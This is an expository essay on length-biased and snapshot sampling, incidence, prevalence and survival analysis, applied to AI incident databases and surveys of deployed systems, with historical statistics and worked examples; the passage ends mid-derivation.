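# Length Bias and Snapshot Sampling in AI Incident and Deployment Data

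## Snapshots, incident records and the rates people want from them

Length bias is the over-representation of long-lasting things in a snapshot, a sample of whatever exists at one moment. A patient who spends thirty nights in hospital is thirty times as likely to be there on a given Tuesday as a patient who spends one, so a survey of the patients there that day makes the typical stay look longer than it is. A survey of running AI systems has the same flaw, because it misses products that failed in their first month and went off the market.

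Records of failures have other flaws. Several public databases collect AI incidents, mostly from news reports. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines an incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. In a fast-growing field, these databases also over-represent failures that come soon after launch, because most of the systems are still young.

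Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, gives four possible reasons for a doubling of recorded incidents in a year: systems fail more often, people report more, detection has improved, or twice as much AI is in use. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, reduce these to three factors: the frequency of harm per unit of use, the amount of use, and the chance that someone notices and reports the harm. A raw count combines all three, so it can't show by itself whether AI is failing more often. For example, if use tripled while reporting habits stayed the same, a doubled count would mean that harm per use had fallen by a third.

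*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) presents rising incident totals under the heading of accelerating harm and treats them as a sign that deployment is outpacing safety work. That may well be true, but the totals would also rise if safety work were keeping pace and use were growing, so showing a widening gap requires other evidence.

A survey of running systems that finds few failures can lead to the opposite mistake of underestimating how often systems fail. Operators tend to switch off systems that fail badly, so the survey covers only those still running. Abraham and colleagues are cautious even when a harm has no recorded cases, which they treat as "absence of evidence".

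### The timeline of one system

A system's history starts with deployment. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) dates deployment from the point when the system enters at least partial working operation. Later, a fault begins and causes harm. Someone detects the harm, someone reports it, and a database may include the report. The operator repairs or withdraws the system, which may happen long before or long after any report appears.

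Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives real dates for most of these steps. In February 2026 the company released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, a programming tool. On 26 March it shipped a change meant to clear the model's old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug repeated the clearing on every later turn, so the model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users complained that sessions were forgetful and repetitive. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and they fixed it on 10 April. Anthropic published its account on 23 April, a reporting delay of 28 days counted from the start of the fault. The harm was mild and may fall outside the OECD definition, but few cases of more serious harm have such a complete set of dates.

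Two other changes hurt the same product that spring. A lower default for how long the model reasons was in place from 4 March to 7 April, and an instruction to keep answers short was in place from 16 to 20 April. The three problems lasted 34, 15 and 4 days. An inspector who checked on one random day in that period would be more than eight times as likely to find the lower reasoning default as the short-answer instruction. An inspector who checked on 12 April would have found none of the three problems.

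A fault can also start weeks before it does most of its harm. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a routing error that began on 5 August 2025 and at first affected about 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4. On 29 August a routine change in how the company distributed traffic made the error far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September but did not finish the rollout to its own platforms until 16 September. An analyst who needs a single "date of failure" could therefore choose any date in a span of about six weeks. The date of detection is also unclear, because in both years the company found early complaints hard to tell from the normal variation in user feedback.

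Outsiders see only parts of this timeline. A snapshot records a system somewhere between deployment and withdrawal, so it shows the system's present age but not its eventual lifetime. An operator's own logs may cover nearly everything, but the public can rarely read them. An incident report starts from the harm and often includes little about what came before or after. The OECD framework has 29 fields, and the only date among them is the optional "date of first known occurrence". It has no field for when the system launched, when the harm ended or when the system was withdrawn. The closest it comes to measuring use is a field for breadth of deployment, with options that run from a pilot project to widespread use across sectors or countries. Nobody can work out from such a form how long the system ran before it failed, or how long the harm went on.

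### Three samples that people confuse

When writers on AI safety refer to failure data, they may mean any of three collections, which differ in how a case enters them.

| Sample | A case is in it if | Stretch of the timeline | What goes missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems running today | the system launched before today and still runs | deployment to withdrawal | systems that operators have already withdrawn |
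| Harms under way today | the harm began before today and has not ended | start of harm to end of harm | short harms that are already over |
| Incidents reported so far | someone noticed the harm and reported it, and a database accepted the report | harm to database entry | harms without a report, or without one yet |

Most running systems are harming nobody at a given moment, and some harms outlast the system that caused them. For example, a fake nude image can circulate for years after the app that made it has closed.

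Length bias directly affects both of these samples. *On the incidence-prevalence relation and length-biased sampling* (2008) states that a disease survey includes a patient only if the time from onset to the end point, such as death, is at least as long as the time from onset to the survey. The paper calls the included patients "long survivors". *Pseudo‐Observation Approach for Length‐Biased Cox Proportional Hazards Model* defines length-biased sampling as selection in proportion to duration, which results when new cases have been arriving at a steady pace. AI launches have not arrived at a steady pace, which changes the size of the distortion.

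In medicine, the effect of length bias on estimates varies a good deal. *Increased risk of rehospitalisation and death in older hospital patients* used one-day hospital surveys and found signs that patients with long stays were over-represented, but weighting the data to compensate changed the estimates only slightly. *Is Dementia More Fatal Than Previously Estimated?* found a much larger effect. Over two years, the hazard ratio for death, which compares the death rate of people with dementia to that of people without it, was about three times as high for new cases as for existing ones, although the new cases were milder. People whose disease progresses quickly die before a study of existing patients can enrol them. Earlier studies had tended to suggest the reverse, but each had looked at only one kind of case. Comparing both kinds within one population revealed the gap.

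Incidents reported so far are a flow sample, a collection of events that happened during a period. A chatbot that did harm for one afternoon can enter the sample, as can one that did harm for three years, and neither has to be running on a particular day. Gaps in the sample come from reporting. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe a funnel that a case has to pass through. Someone must be able to detect the harm and recognise AI as its cause. A record has to survive and reach a person willing to report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fall within its scope. A fatal crash of a driverless car gets through easily. Their example of a case that does not is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes until its owner replaces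 it, without anyone ever naming the pattern.

Slow harms are less likely to be reported. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of incidents involving children, notes that emotional dependency and subtle persuasion rarely produce a discrete event that anyone could report. So although a snapshot of current harms contains too many long ones, an incident database probably contains too few. But a fault that lasts for months also gives more people the chance to notice it, and which effect is stronger presumably depends on the harm. Reports also arrive days or months late, according to Abraham and colleagues, so incidents in the most recent period are undercounted.

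### Borrowed terms

Epidemiology and reliability engineering have had names for the quantities involved for decades, though Rao and colleagues describe the terminology of AI monitoring as still developing. The AI examples below are invented.

*Incidence* is the rate at which new failures or harms begin. For example, a bank's fraud-detection model might wrongly lock another 20 customers out of their accounts each month. *Prevalence* is the number or share in a given state, such as the customers who are locked out on 1 June (point prevalence) or at any time during June (period prevalence). *Duration* is the time spent in that state, in this case the weeks between losing access and getting it back. Prevalence can rise while incidence stays the same if duration increases. Oregon State University's *Measures of Disease Frequency*, an open textbook chapter, gives the example of HIV in the late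 1990s, when prevalence rose although incidence was steady, because new drugs were keeping patients alive. Similarly, the bank could double the number of customers locked out on a given day by handling complaints more slowly, even if it made no more mistakes.

*Exposure* is the amount of use in which harm could occur, which Mengesha and colleagues call "the opportunity for harm to occur". For a tutoring chatbot, it might be the number of conversations with pupils. A *launch cohort* is all the systems deployed in the same period, followed forward whether or not they fail. An example is every CV-screening tool that went live in the first quarter of 2025, including those that lasted only a week.

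The remaining terms describe missing data, and engineers use them for machines much as doctors do for patients. *Survival Models for Predictive Maintenance and Remaining Useful Life* (Shadi, Mirshekali and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fleet of power transformers that an operator has monitored since 1980. Any unit that failed before 1980 is absent from the data, which contain no sign that it existed. This is *left truncation*. A public register of algorithms that opened in 2024 has the same problem, because it omits every system that agencies scrapped in 2023. *Right truncation* is the absence of cases whose failure or report has not happened yet. For example, a copy of an incident database made in December lacks the November harms that newspapers won't cover until spring.

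*Right censoring* is a milder problem, because the case is in the data and only its ending is unknown. A delivery robot still at work on the last day of a study is right-censored. Shadi and colleagues point out that equipment replaced before it breaks is right-censored too. This is what usually happens to AI models, because companies retire working versions when newer ones are ready. If a company retired the old version because staff had seen it start to go wrong, the record leaves out a developing failure.

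Censoring and left truncation bias survival estimates in opposite directions when an analyst ignores them. In *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024) simulated lifetimes with a true median of 25. Discarding the censored cases, just under a third of the total, lowered the estimated median to about 22, because long lifetimes are the most likely to be censored. When they added left truncation, 42% of cases ended before observation began and were missing from the data, and ignoring this made survival look too good. A common way to make the second mistake is to count all the trouble-free time since launch for systems that survive today. Oregon State University warns against the same step in a heart study that people enter at 50. Counting their fifty healthy years biases the result because people who fell ill at 45 are not in the study.

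### Three questions with three answers

A regulator deciding whether to license a type of product may want to know what share of launched systems fail. An insurer will care more about the number of failures per system-month (one system operating for one month). A health or consumer agency that has to staff a helpline needs to know how many people are suffering harm now. All three are reasonable questions, and their answers can differ widely even when they are based on the same facts.

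In a hypothetical launch cohort, 100 customer-service chatbots go live on 1 January. A failure is a harmful malfunction that leads the operator to withdraw the system. Twenty chatbots fail at the end of March, and the other 80 run to the end of the year. Each failure leaves 50 people with a wrong bill that takes a month to correct.

- The share that fail within the year is 20 out of 100, or 20%.
- The 80 survivors contribute 960 system-months and the 20 failures contribute 60, so the rate is 20 failures in 1,020 system-months, or about 1.96 per 100.
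- The number of people suffering harm is 1,000 in the middle of April and zero on 31 December.

A surveyor who checks every chatbot running on 31 December finds 80 systems and no failures. If the bills took two years to correct, the number suffering harm on that day would be 1,000, but the share of failures, the monthly rate and the surveyor's finding would not change.

The rate per system-month also has a weakness, because it does not show how long each system was followed. Oregon State University notes that 100 people followed for one month and one person followed for 100 months yield the same total of person-months. This would not matter if systems failed at a constant rate, but Shadi and colleagues describe a "bathtub" pattern in equipment, with many failures early in life, few in the middle and more again with age. AI products may or may not follow this pattern. If they fail mostly when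 new, a rate from a young fleet will overstate the risk of an old one, so the rate is hard to use without the length of follow-up.

Analysts must also choose a unit of exposure. For hospital AI, Santoro considers counting every output of the model, every clinical decision it informed, or every patient encounter in which it was active. A single stay can trigger hundreds of outputs that no clinician looks at, so the same injuries would produce a far lower rate per output than per encounter. Mengesha and colleagues try to make such choices explicit with a question template, "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?", where S is the subject at risk, O the opportunity for harm, R the risk event and T the timeframe.

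A snapshot is the right way to count the people suffering harm now. Long harms are more likely to appear in it, but this is not an error, because they do make up more of the present burden. For harms that are very common or too private to reach a newspaper, Mengesha and colleagues recommend prevalence surveys and data from the companies that run the systems. Length bias becomes a mistake when someone treats the cases in a snapshot as typical of all the harms that ever began, or the systems still running as typical of all that ever launched.

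## Length-biased sampling, 1925 to 1969

The mathematics of length bias grew out of practical questions about the size of follicles in an organ, the causes of disease, the length of textile fibres and the benefits of cancer screening. *On the incidence-prevalence relation and length-biased sampling* traces the idea to the statisticians Sven Wicksell (1925), Jerzy Neyman (1955) and David Cox (1969), among others. *Sample Size Determination Under Selection Bias* (2026), a paper about studies of existing patients, still cites all three.

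### Wicksell's spheres

Wicksell wanted to know the sizes of follicles, which are roughly spherical. Anatomists could not observe them whole, so they cut sections of the organ after death and measured the circles where the cut passed through follicles. *Wicksell's problem in local stereology* mentions that Günter Bach called this the "tomato salad problem", meaning the problem of working out the sizes of tomatoes from their slices alone.

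The circles differ in size from the spheres for two reasons. A random cut hits a sphere with a probability proportional to its diameter, so it is more likely to hit a large one. Most cuts also miss the centre, so the circle is narrower than the sphere. Wicksell found an equation that links the two sets of sizes if the spheres are spread evenly through the organ, with the same mix of sizes everywhere.

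In a hypothetical example, an organ contains equal numbers of spheres with radii of 1 mm and 3 mm. Three quarters of the spheres that a cut hits are large, so their average radius is 2.5 mm, although the true average is 2 mm. A circle's radius, averaged over every position of the cut, is π/4 of the sphere's, or about 79%, so the average circle has a radius of 1.96 mm. The oversampling of large spheres and the smaller radii of the circles happen to nearly cancel here. If all the spheres were the same size, there would be no oversampling, and the circles would be 21% too small on average.

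A survey of running AI systems has the same geometry in one dimension. Each system's lifetime is a line segment on a timeline, and the survey date is more likely to cross a long segment than a short one.

### The inspection paradox

The same bias affects a passenger waiting for a bus. In *Size bias for one and all*, Arratia, Goldstein and Kochman (2013) discuss a well-known version from the probability theorist William Feller. Suppose buses arrive at random, ten minutes apart on average. The time since the last bus doesn't affect the time until the next one, so the average wait should be ten minutes whenever the passenger arrives. A second argument gives a different answer. The passenger arrives during a gap between buses, and the gaps average ten minutes, so by symmetry the average wait should be five.

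The correct average wait is 10 minutes, although Feller found fault with both arguments. A passenger who arrives at an arbitrary moment is more likely to arrive during a long gap between buses than a short one. When buses arrive at random, the gap in which the passenger arrives averages 20 minutes, and the average wait is half of that.

The effect depends on how uneven the gaps are. If buses come exactly every ten minutes, the average wait is five minutes. If the gaps alternate between 2 and 18 minutes, they still average ten, but nine in ten passengers arrive during a long one. Passengers then arrive in gaps that average 16.4 minutes, and they wait 8.2 minutes on average. Arratia and colleagues show that the average wait can be half the average gap or any larger multiple of it.

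This is also called the inspection paradox, because an inspector who checks a machine at a random moment tends to find a part that will last longer than most. *Relay Races and Revolving Doors* gives an example from a 209-mile relay race, where a runner rarely meets anyone moving at a similar pace. The author, who teaches statistics, was overtaken by much faster runners and passed much slower ones, and at first mistook this for a sign that the race attracted few people of middling speed.

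### The formula for a snapshot

Suppose operators launch AI systems at a constant rate of λ per month. Let f(x) be the density of durations among all launched systems, so that a share f(x)dx of them last between x and x + dx months, and let μ be the mean duration.

A system that lasts x months in total is running on the survey date only if it launched within the previous x months. Operators launched λx systems in that time, and a share f(x)dx of those have the duration in question. The snapshot therefore contains λx f(x)dx systems with a duration of about x. Summing over all durations gives λμ running systems. Dividing the first quantity by the second cancels λ and gives the density of durations in the snapshot:

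g(x) = x f(x)/μ

The mean of this density is the average of x² among launches, divided by μ. The average of x² equals μ² + σ², where σ is the standard deviation. So the mean duration in the snapshot is

(μ² + σ²)/μ = μ(1 + CV²)

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is σ/μ. If every system lasts equally long, CV is zero and the snapshot mean is correct. If systems fail at a constant rate regardless of age, CV is 1 and the snapshot mean is double the mean for launches. The random buses are an example of this, with a gap of 20 minutes in place of ten.

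These are total durations, which nobody knows on the survey date. Asgharian and Wolfson (2005), in *Asymptotic Behavior of the Unconditional NPMLE of the Length-Biased Survivor Function*, note that under constant incidence the survey date is equally likely to fall at any point in a lifetime. The average age of running systems is therefore half the snapshot mean, or μ(1 + CV²)/2. This can be above or below μ, so if someone uses it to estimate how long a launch lasts, the direction of the error is unclear.

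The derivation assumes that the launch rate has been constant for at least as long as the longest-lived systems run, and that durations have the same distribution for old and new launches. *On the incidence-prevalence relation and length-biased sampling* describes constant incidence as roughly true of several diseases, including schizophrenia and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (a disease of the motor nerves), but doubtful for infections. The first assumption fails for AI because launches have been growing. The second fails if, for example, companies start replacing their products more often.

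### Two types of AI system

In this invented example, both assumptions hold. A failure is a breakdown that makes the operator withdraw the system for good. Operators launch one system of each type every month. The fast type always fails after 2 months and the slow type after 24.

| | Fast type | Slow type | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launches per month | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Share of launches | 50% | 50% | 100% |
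| Duration in months | 2 | 24 | 13 on average |
| Systems running at any moment | 2 | 24 | 26 |
| Share of the snapshot | 8% | 92% | 100% |
| Failures per month | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Failures per system-month | 0.5 | 0.042 | 0.077 |

The slow type makes up half of the launches but 24/26, or 92%, of the snapshot. The mean duration is 13 months for launches and (2 × 2 + 24 × 24)/26, or 22.3 months, in the snapshot. The formula gives the same result. The standard deviation is 11 months, so CV is 11/13, CV² is 0.716, and 13 × (1 + 0.716) is 22.3 months.

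Half of all launched systems are of a type that fails within a year, but that type makes up only 8% of running systems. A surveyor who used 8% as the risk for a new product would understate it more than sixfold. The chance of getting the longer-lived type is 92% for a customer who picks a running system at random, but 50% for one who buys a system on its launch day.

The failure rate is 2 failures a month across 26 running systems, or 0.077 per system-month. This is the correct rate for exposure, so an insurer that covers every running system should expect two claims a month and can use the rate to set its premiums.

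The same number is misleading as a predictor of whether a new launch will fail. Someone who applied 0.077 to every system at every age would predict that about 14% of launches fail by the end of the second month and about 60% by the end of the first year. The true figure is 50% at both points. The fast type fails at twelve times the rate of the slow type, but it contributes only 2 of the 26 system-months in each month, so the average mostly reflects the slow type. An analyst can avoid this error by following a launch cohort or calculating the rate separately for each month of age.

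A complete log of failures would not be length-biased in this example. Once the slow type has been on the market for two years, each month adds one failure of each type, which matches the mix of launches. This depends on steady launches and full reporting, and neither condition holds for real incident databases.

### Neyman's problem with comparisons

Neyman was concerned with studies that look for the causes of a disease among people who already have it. *Statistical Aspects of the Analysis of Data From Retrospective Studies of Disease* (Mantel and Haenszel, 1959) explains the problem. Researchers compare patients with healthy people to see which group had more exposure to some factor. If the patients are a cross-section of everyone alive with the disease, they include many who have been ill for years. Anything that helps patients survive will be common among them, and researchers may mistake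 it for a cause. For example, a drug that had no effect on who fell ill but doubled how long patients lived with the disease would double the number of patients who take it, and so would look dangerous.

Differences in duration can reverse a comparison. In an invented example, 1,000 companies use a chatbot hosted by the vendor, and another 1,000 run a copy on their own servers. Each month, harmful faults begin in 10 of the hosted chatbots and 5 of the self-hosted ones. The vendor repairs a fault in one month, but self-hosting companies take six months to install a fix. On any given day, about 10 hosted chatbots and 30 self-hosted ones are doing harm. Someone who saw only this snapshot might conclude that self-hosting triples the risk of a fault, when it actually halves that risk. The ratio in the snapshot is the ratio of new faults multiplied by the ratio of durations, or 0.5 × 6 = 3. A regulator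 who relied on the snapshot might push companies towards hosted chatbots, which develop faults more often, when the better response would be to speed up repairs.

Sackett (1979), in *Bias in Analytic Research*, named this problem "prevalence-incidence (Neyman) bias". His definition is broader than length bias because it also covers mild or silent cases that a late study misses and cases in which evidence of the exposure has disappeared. He points out that the error can overstate or understate an exposure's risk. For example, an exposure that kills patients quickly will look safer than it is because few of them will be left to study.

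Sackett's main example shows that such gaps are not always due to survival. In the Framingham Study, researchers followed men over time and found that the odds of developing coronary disease were 2.40 times as high for men in the top quarter for cholesterol as for the rest. When they instead compared men who had the disease at the sixth examination with men who did not, the ratio was only 1.16. The gap was similar when they limited the first analysis to men who had survived to the sixth examination. They suggested that patients had become more careful about their diet after falling ill. A survey of AI systems could mislead in the same way if operators add safeguards after an incident, because the systems with the worst histories would then have the most safeguards.

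A factor distorts the comparison if it shortens survival with the disease, but not if it raises deaths from other causes equally among people with and without the disease. A vendor's bankruptcy is like the second case, because it removes the vendor's sound products along with its faulty ones.

Mantel and Haenszel recommend studying newly diagnosed patients, which they say minimises the problem. Sackett is stricter, and thinks a study that starts from cases can't overcome the bias, so researchers have to follow exposed and unexposed people from the beginning. An example in Catalog of Bias' *Prevalence-incidence (Neyman) bias* supports him, although the entry recommends using new cases to avoid the bias. A study of pneumonia patients admitted to hospital omits those who died before admission, even if it enrolls every patient on arrival. Catalog of Bias says it found no formal investigations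 of how much the bias matters in practice, though the dementia study that found a threefold difference between new and existing cases comes close.

### Cox's fibres and the correction

Cox examined a standard industrial method of measuring textile fibres. As Arratia and colleagues describe it, someone gripped some of the fibres with a pincer, removed the loose ones, and measured the rest. Longer fibres were more likely to be gripped. Cox proposed adapted estimators for cases where the manufacturer could not improve the sampling.

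The same pattern is common in surveys. *Uniform convergence of the empirical cumulative distribution function under informative selection* (2012) gives the example of interviewers at a shopping mall or on a fishing beach, who are more likely to meet people who stay longer. In wildlife counts, large groups of animals are easier to spot.

The correction reverses the formula for g(x). A duration of x is over-represented in proportion to x, so each completed duration should have a weight of 1/x. Rearranging g(x) = x f(x)/μ gives

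f(x) = μ g(x)/x

Because f must sum to 1 over all durations, 1/μ is the average value of 1/x in the snapshot. With n completed durations x₁ to xₙ, the estimate of the mean duration among launches is therefore

n/(1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ)

which is the harmonic mean. To estimate the share of launches that fail within a year, an analyst adds up 1/x for the systems that lasted less than a year and divides by the total of 1/x for all systems.

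In the two-type example, each of the 2 fast systems has a weight of 1/2, and each of the 24 slow ones has a weight of 1/24. The weights for each type add up to 1, so each type correctly accounts for half of the launches. The estimated mean is 26/2, or 13 months.

Such corrections can be large in real data. Mantel and Haenszel explain that a family with three cases of a disease may be three times as likely to enter a study as a family with one, because any of the three patients could bring it in. One study had reported that gastric cancer was four times as common as expected among patients' relatives. After Haenszel corrected for the families' chances of selection, the excess fell to about 60%. Asgharian and Wolfson report that adjusting for left truncation lowered an estimate of median survival with dementia from 6.6 years to 3.3.

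The weights require completed durations, so a surveyor has to wait for the running systems to fail or use a method that allows for right censoring. The weighted estimate also depends heavily on the few short durations in the sample. Suppose an analyst draws 26 running systems at random from a large market with the same mix as in the example. The sample should contain 2 fast systems on average, but it could easily contain 1 or 3. With 1, the estimated mean duration is 16.9 months, and with 3 it is 10.6. About one sample in eight would contain no fast systems. Weighting can't correct for their absence, so the analyst would conclude that every launch lasts 24 months.

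### Screening for cancer

Marvin Zelen and Manning Feinleib published a theory of screening for chronic disease in 1969. *Fitting a Model of the Mortality Reductions* (Hanley, Liu and Saarela, 2016) reproduces its opening page. Public health programmes were already testing for cervical cancer, glaucoma and diabetes, but Zelen and Feinleib knew of only a few diseases with clear evidence that early detection helped.

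In their model, a person moves from a disease-free state to a pre-clinical state, in which a test could detect the disease, and then to a clinical state with symptoms. The benefit of screening depends on the lead time, which is the time between detection and when symptoms would have appeared. They showed how to estimate the mean lead time from observable quantities. They also considered a version in which some people with pre-clinical disease never develop symptoms.

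A single examination is a snapshot of the pre-clinical state, so it over-represents cases that progress slowly. If new cases arise steadily and the test never misses one, the mean lead time, which is how much earlier screening detects the disease, is half the length-biased mean of the pre-clinical period. Disease that progresses slowly before diagnosis often does so afterwards, so patients found by screening tend to live longer whether or not early treatment helps them.

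In an invented example, two cancers are equally common and treatment is useless against both. The fast one is detectable for 1 year before symptoms appear and kills 2 years after they do. The slow one is detectable for 4 years before symptoms and kills 10 years after. Without screening, patients live an average of 6 years from diagnosis. A single perfect examination of the population would find four slow cancers for every fast one. The patients it found would live an average of 10.1 years from diagnosis, though none would live longer than they would have without screening. Of the 4.1 extra years, 2.4 come from length bias and 1.7 from measuring survival from an earlier diagnosis.

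*Weighted empirical likelihood in some two-sample semiparametric models* (2008) notes that real screening programmes usually examine people at fixed intervals, which changes the calculation. With a perfect test every two years, later rounds would find half of the fast cancers and all of the slow ones. The slow type would then make up two thirds of the cancers found, compared with four fifths in the first round. Once a cancer is detectable for longer than the interval, extra time does not raise its chance of being found, because the programme is already certain to find it.

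Randomised trials avoid both errors by comparing deaths among everyone offered screening with deaths among everyone given usual care. Zelen and Feinleib mentioned a mammography programme then under way at the Health Insurance Plan of Greater New York. Ping Hu and Zelen wrote in 1997 that this trial had shown a reduction in breast cancer deaths and seven other trials had since added evidence.

A one-off audit of AI systems for hidden faults has the same weakness as a single screening examination. It mostly finds faults that can stay in a system for a long time before they do harm, and those may well be the milder ones. A long trouble-free period after each discovery is therefore weak evidence that audits prevent harm. Choosing at random which systems to audit, then comparing the number of harms in audited and unaudited systems, would give better evidence.

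## Recovering incidence from prevalence, 1970s to 2000s

An analyst who knows how long cases last can use a snapshot to work out how often new ones begin. Steady launches at a rate of λ keep λμ systems running, and epidemiologists apply the same relation to people. Let λ be the number of new cases per person per year, μ the mean duration in years, and P the point prevalence. Then

P = λμ

and the incidence λ is P/μ. Suppose a faulty fraud model keeps 0.5% of a bank's customers locked out of their accounts on a typical day, and a lockout lasts two weeks on average. Then 0.25% of customers lose access each week, which makes 13 lockouts per 100 customers a year. (This example is invented, as are the other AI examples in this section apart from OpenAI's figures.)

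A single survey can measure prevalence, but measuring incidence directly requires following a large healthy group for years. Addona, Asgharian and Wolfson add in *On the incidence-prevalence relation and length-biased sampling* that researchers need a new incidence study for each population they study.

### When the relation holds

The relation requires a steady state, in which as many cases begin as end. *Type 1 diabetes in 2017* used the relation in the other direction, to estimate patient numbers from incidence, and describes the steady state as a year in which new cases equal deaths among patients. In a population of N people, λN cases begin each year. If cases last μ years on average, PN/μ of the PN existing cases end each year. Setting the two numbers equal gives P = λμ.

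This λ is a rate per member of the whole population, including people who already have the condition and so can't develop it. Let ID, the incidence density, be the rate among people who don't have it. The number of new cases is then ID × (1 − P)N, and the balance becomes

P/(1 − P) = ID × μ

The left side is the odds of having the condition. Reichenheim and Coutinho (2010), in *Measures and models for causal inference in cross-sectional studies*, write the same relation as ID = P/((1 − P)T), where T is the mean duration. At a prevalence of 1%, the simple form and the odds form differ by about 1%. The gap is much larger if half of a company's chatbots have an open fault at any time and a fault lasts six months. The simple form then gives one new fault per chatbot per calendar year, and the odds form gives two per year of fault-free operation. Both are correct, because the average chatbot is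 free of faults for only half the year. But quoting the first number as the risk for a working chatbot would understate that risk by half.

High prevalence also distorts comparisons. If one type of system develops 0.2 faults per fault-free year and another develops 0.6, and every fault lasts a year, their prevalences are 16.7% and 37.5%. The second type develops faults at three times the rate, but its prevalence is only 2.25 times as high. The ratio of their prevalence odds is exactly 3. *Reporting of structural population assumptions in prevalence-based studies of animal feeding operations*, a review of research on the health of people near livestock farms, treats a prevalence below 10% as low enough to compare prevalences directly. A direct comparison also requires a steady state and equal durations in both groups, and the exposure must come before the outcome.

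When prevalence is not in a steady state, dividing it by duration can make incidence look too low or too high. Suppose a new kind of fault appears in January, starts in 1% of all systems each month, and lasts 12 months. By the end of March about 3% of systems have it, and dividing by 12 gives 0.25% a month, a quarter of the true incidence. The estimate becomes correct only after a year. Now suppose prevalence has settled at 12% and engineers learn to fix new faults in six months. An analyst who divides the old 12% by the new duration gets 2% a month, double the true incidence. Steady growth in launches causes a longer-lasting error.

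Finally, the survey has to find all the cases. *Quantifying the duration of the preclinical detectable phase in cancer screening*, a systematic review, includes eight studies that used the relation to estimate how long a cancer is detectable before symptoms, by dividing the prevalence at screening by the incidence of cancer. If screening finds 6 cancers per 1,000 people and 2 per 1,000 develop symptoms each year, the estimate is three years. If the test misses a quarter of cancers, the true prevalence is 8 per 1,000 and the estimate should be four years. Cancers that would never have caused symptoms make the estimate too long, because they add to the prevalence but not to the incidence of symptomatic disease.

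### Following existing cases forward

The mean duration is usually the hardest number to get. Durations in a snapshot are length-biased, and most of them are unfinished. The prevalent-cohort design deals with both problems:

1. Survey a population and find everyone who has the condition.
2. Establish when each case began.
3. Follow the cases until they end or the study does.
4. Estimate survival from onset, but count each case as at risk only from its entry into the study.

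The fourth step corrects for left truncation. Alligon and colleagues explain that a case is at risk at a given duration if it has entered the study, has not yet had the event and has not been lost to follow-up. At each duration where an event occurs, the analyst divides the number of events by the number of cases at risk, then subtracts the result from 1 to get the share that survive that point. Multiplying these shares together gives the survival curve.

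For example, an inspector finds six chatbots running on 1 January and follows them for a year. A chatbot counts as failed if a harmful malfunction leads its operator to withdraw it.

| Chatbot | Age at survey (months) | Age when last observed (months) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | failed |
| B | 2 | 6 | failed |
| C | 2 | 14 | still running |
| D | 5 | 9 | failed |
| E | 8 | 12 | failed |
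| F | 10 | 22 | still running |

Chatbot A failed at three months. Only A, B and C were under observation at that age, so two thirds survived. Chatbot D had also once been three months old, but the inspector would never have found it if it had failed in its first five months, so those months provide no evidence about the risk. Three chatbots were also under observation at each of the other three failures, so the estimated share that run for more than a year is (2/3)⁴, or 20%. An analyst who counted all six as under observation from launch would get 33%.

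Even the 20% applies only to chatbots that reach one month, because the youngest in the survey was that old and the method can't recover failures at unobserved ages. Azzato, Greenberg and colleagues (2009) say in *Prevalent cases in observational studies of cancer survival* that their results likewise do not extend to patients who died too soon after diagnosis to enrol.

They tested the correction on 4,470 women with breast cancer in England, of whom 1,231 had joined the study within six months of diagnosis and 3,239 later. The estimated effects of tumour stage and grade on survival were similar whether they used only the early group or everyone. The estimated effect of oestrogen-receptor status at first differed between the two analyses. Women with receptor-positive tumours had lower death rates for about eight years after diagnosis and higher ones later, and the analyses had different numbers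 of women at risk in each period. The difference disappeared when the model allowed the effect to change over time.

The correction needs each case's date of onset. It also assumes that, after adjusting for known differences between cases, the time of entry is unrelated to when the event happens. A register that added AI systems mainly after complaints would violate this assumption, because many systems would enter just before their operators withdrew them.

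### Cohorts with unknown onset

Many early HIV studies enrolled people who were already infected and did not know when their infection had begun, so researchers could measure only the time since enrolment. Ron Brookmeyer and Mitchell Gail described the resulting problems in *Biases in Prevalent Cohorts* (1987).

One bias is onset confounding. The risk of developing AIDS rises with time since infection, so if people in one city caught HIV five years before enrolment and people in another caught it one year before, the first group will develop AIDS sooner after enrolment. A researcher could mistake this for a difference between the cities in how fast the disease progresses.

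The other bias is differential length-biased sampling. If a trait speeds up the disease, many people with the trait who caught HIV long ago will have developed AIDS before the study opened and so can't join. People with the trait who do join tend to have newer infections and a lower immediate risk, which makes the trait look less harmful than it is. Neither bias would arise if the risk stayed constant after infection.

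Researchers can measure these biases in a group with known infection dates, such as the more than 1,200 Italian adults in *Long-term Perspective on the Prevalent-Cohort Biases in Studies of Human Immunodeficiency Virus*. For studies where the onset is known, *Statistical models for prevalent cohort data* (Wang, Brookmeyer and Jewell, 1993) compares models based on time since onset with models based on time in the study. A survey of AI systems that omits launch dates allows only the second kind of model. With such a model, if failures are concentrated soon after launch, a vendor with mostly new products will look worse than one with mostly old products, even if their products are equally reliable at every age.

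### Assuming constant incidence

The left-truncation method makes no assumption about when cases began, so it does not use the information in their ages at entry. If new cases arrive at a steady pace and very few cases in a snapshot are old, cases must end quickly. An estimator that assumes constant incidence can use this information.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Tree-based methods for length-biased survival data*, set out the difference. Let f(x) be the density of durations among all new cases and S(a) the share that last longer than a. Under constant incidence, a case that enters at age a and ends at duration x contributes

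f(x)/μ = f(x)/S(a) × S(a)/μ

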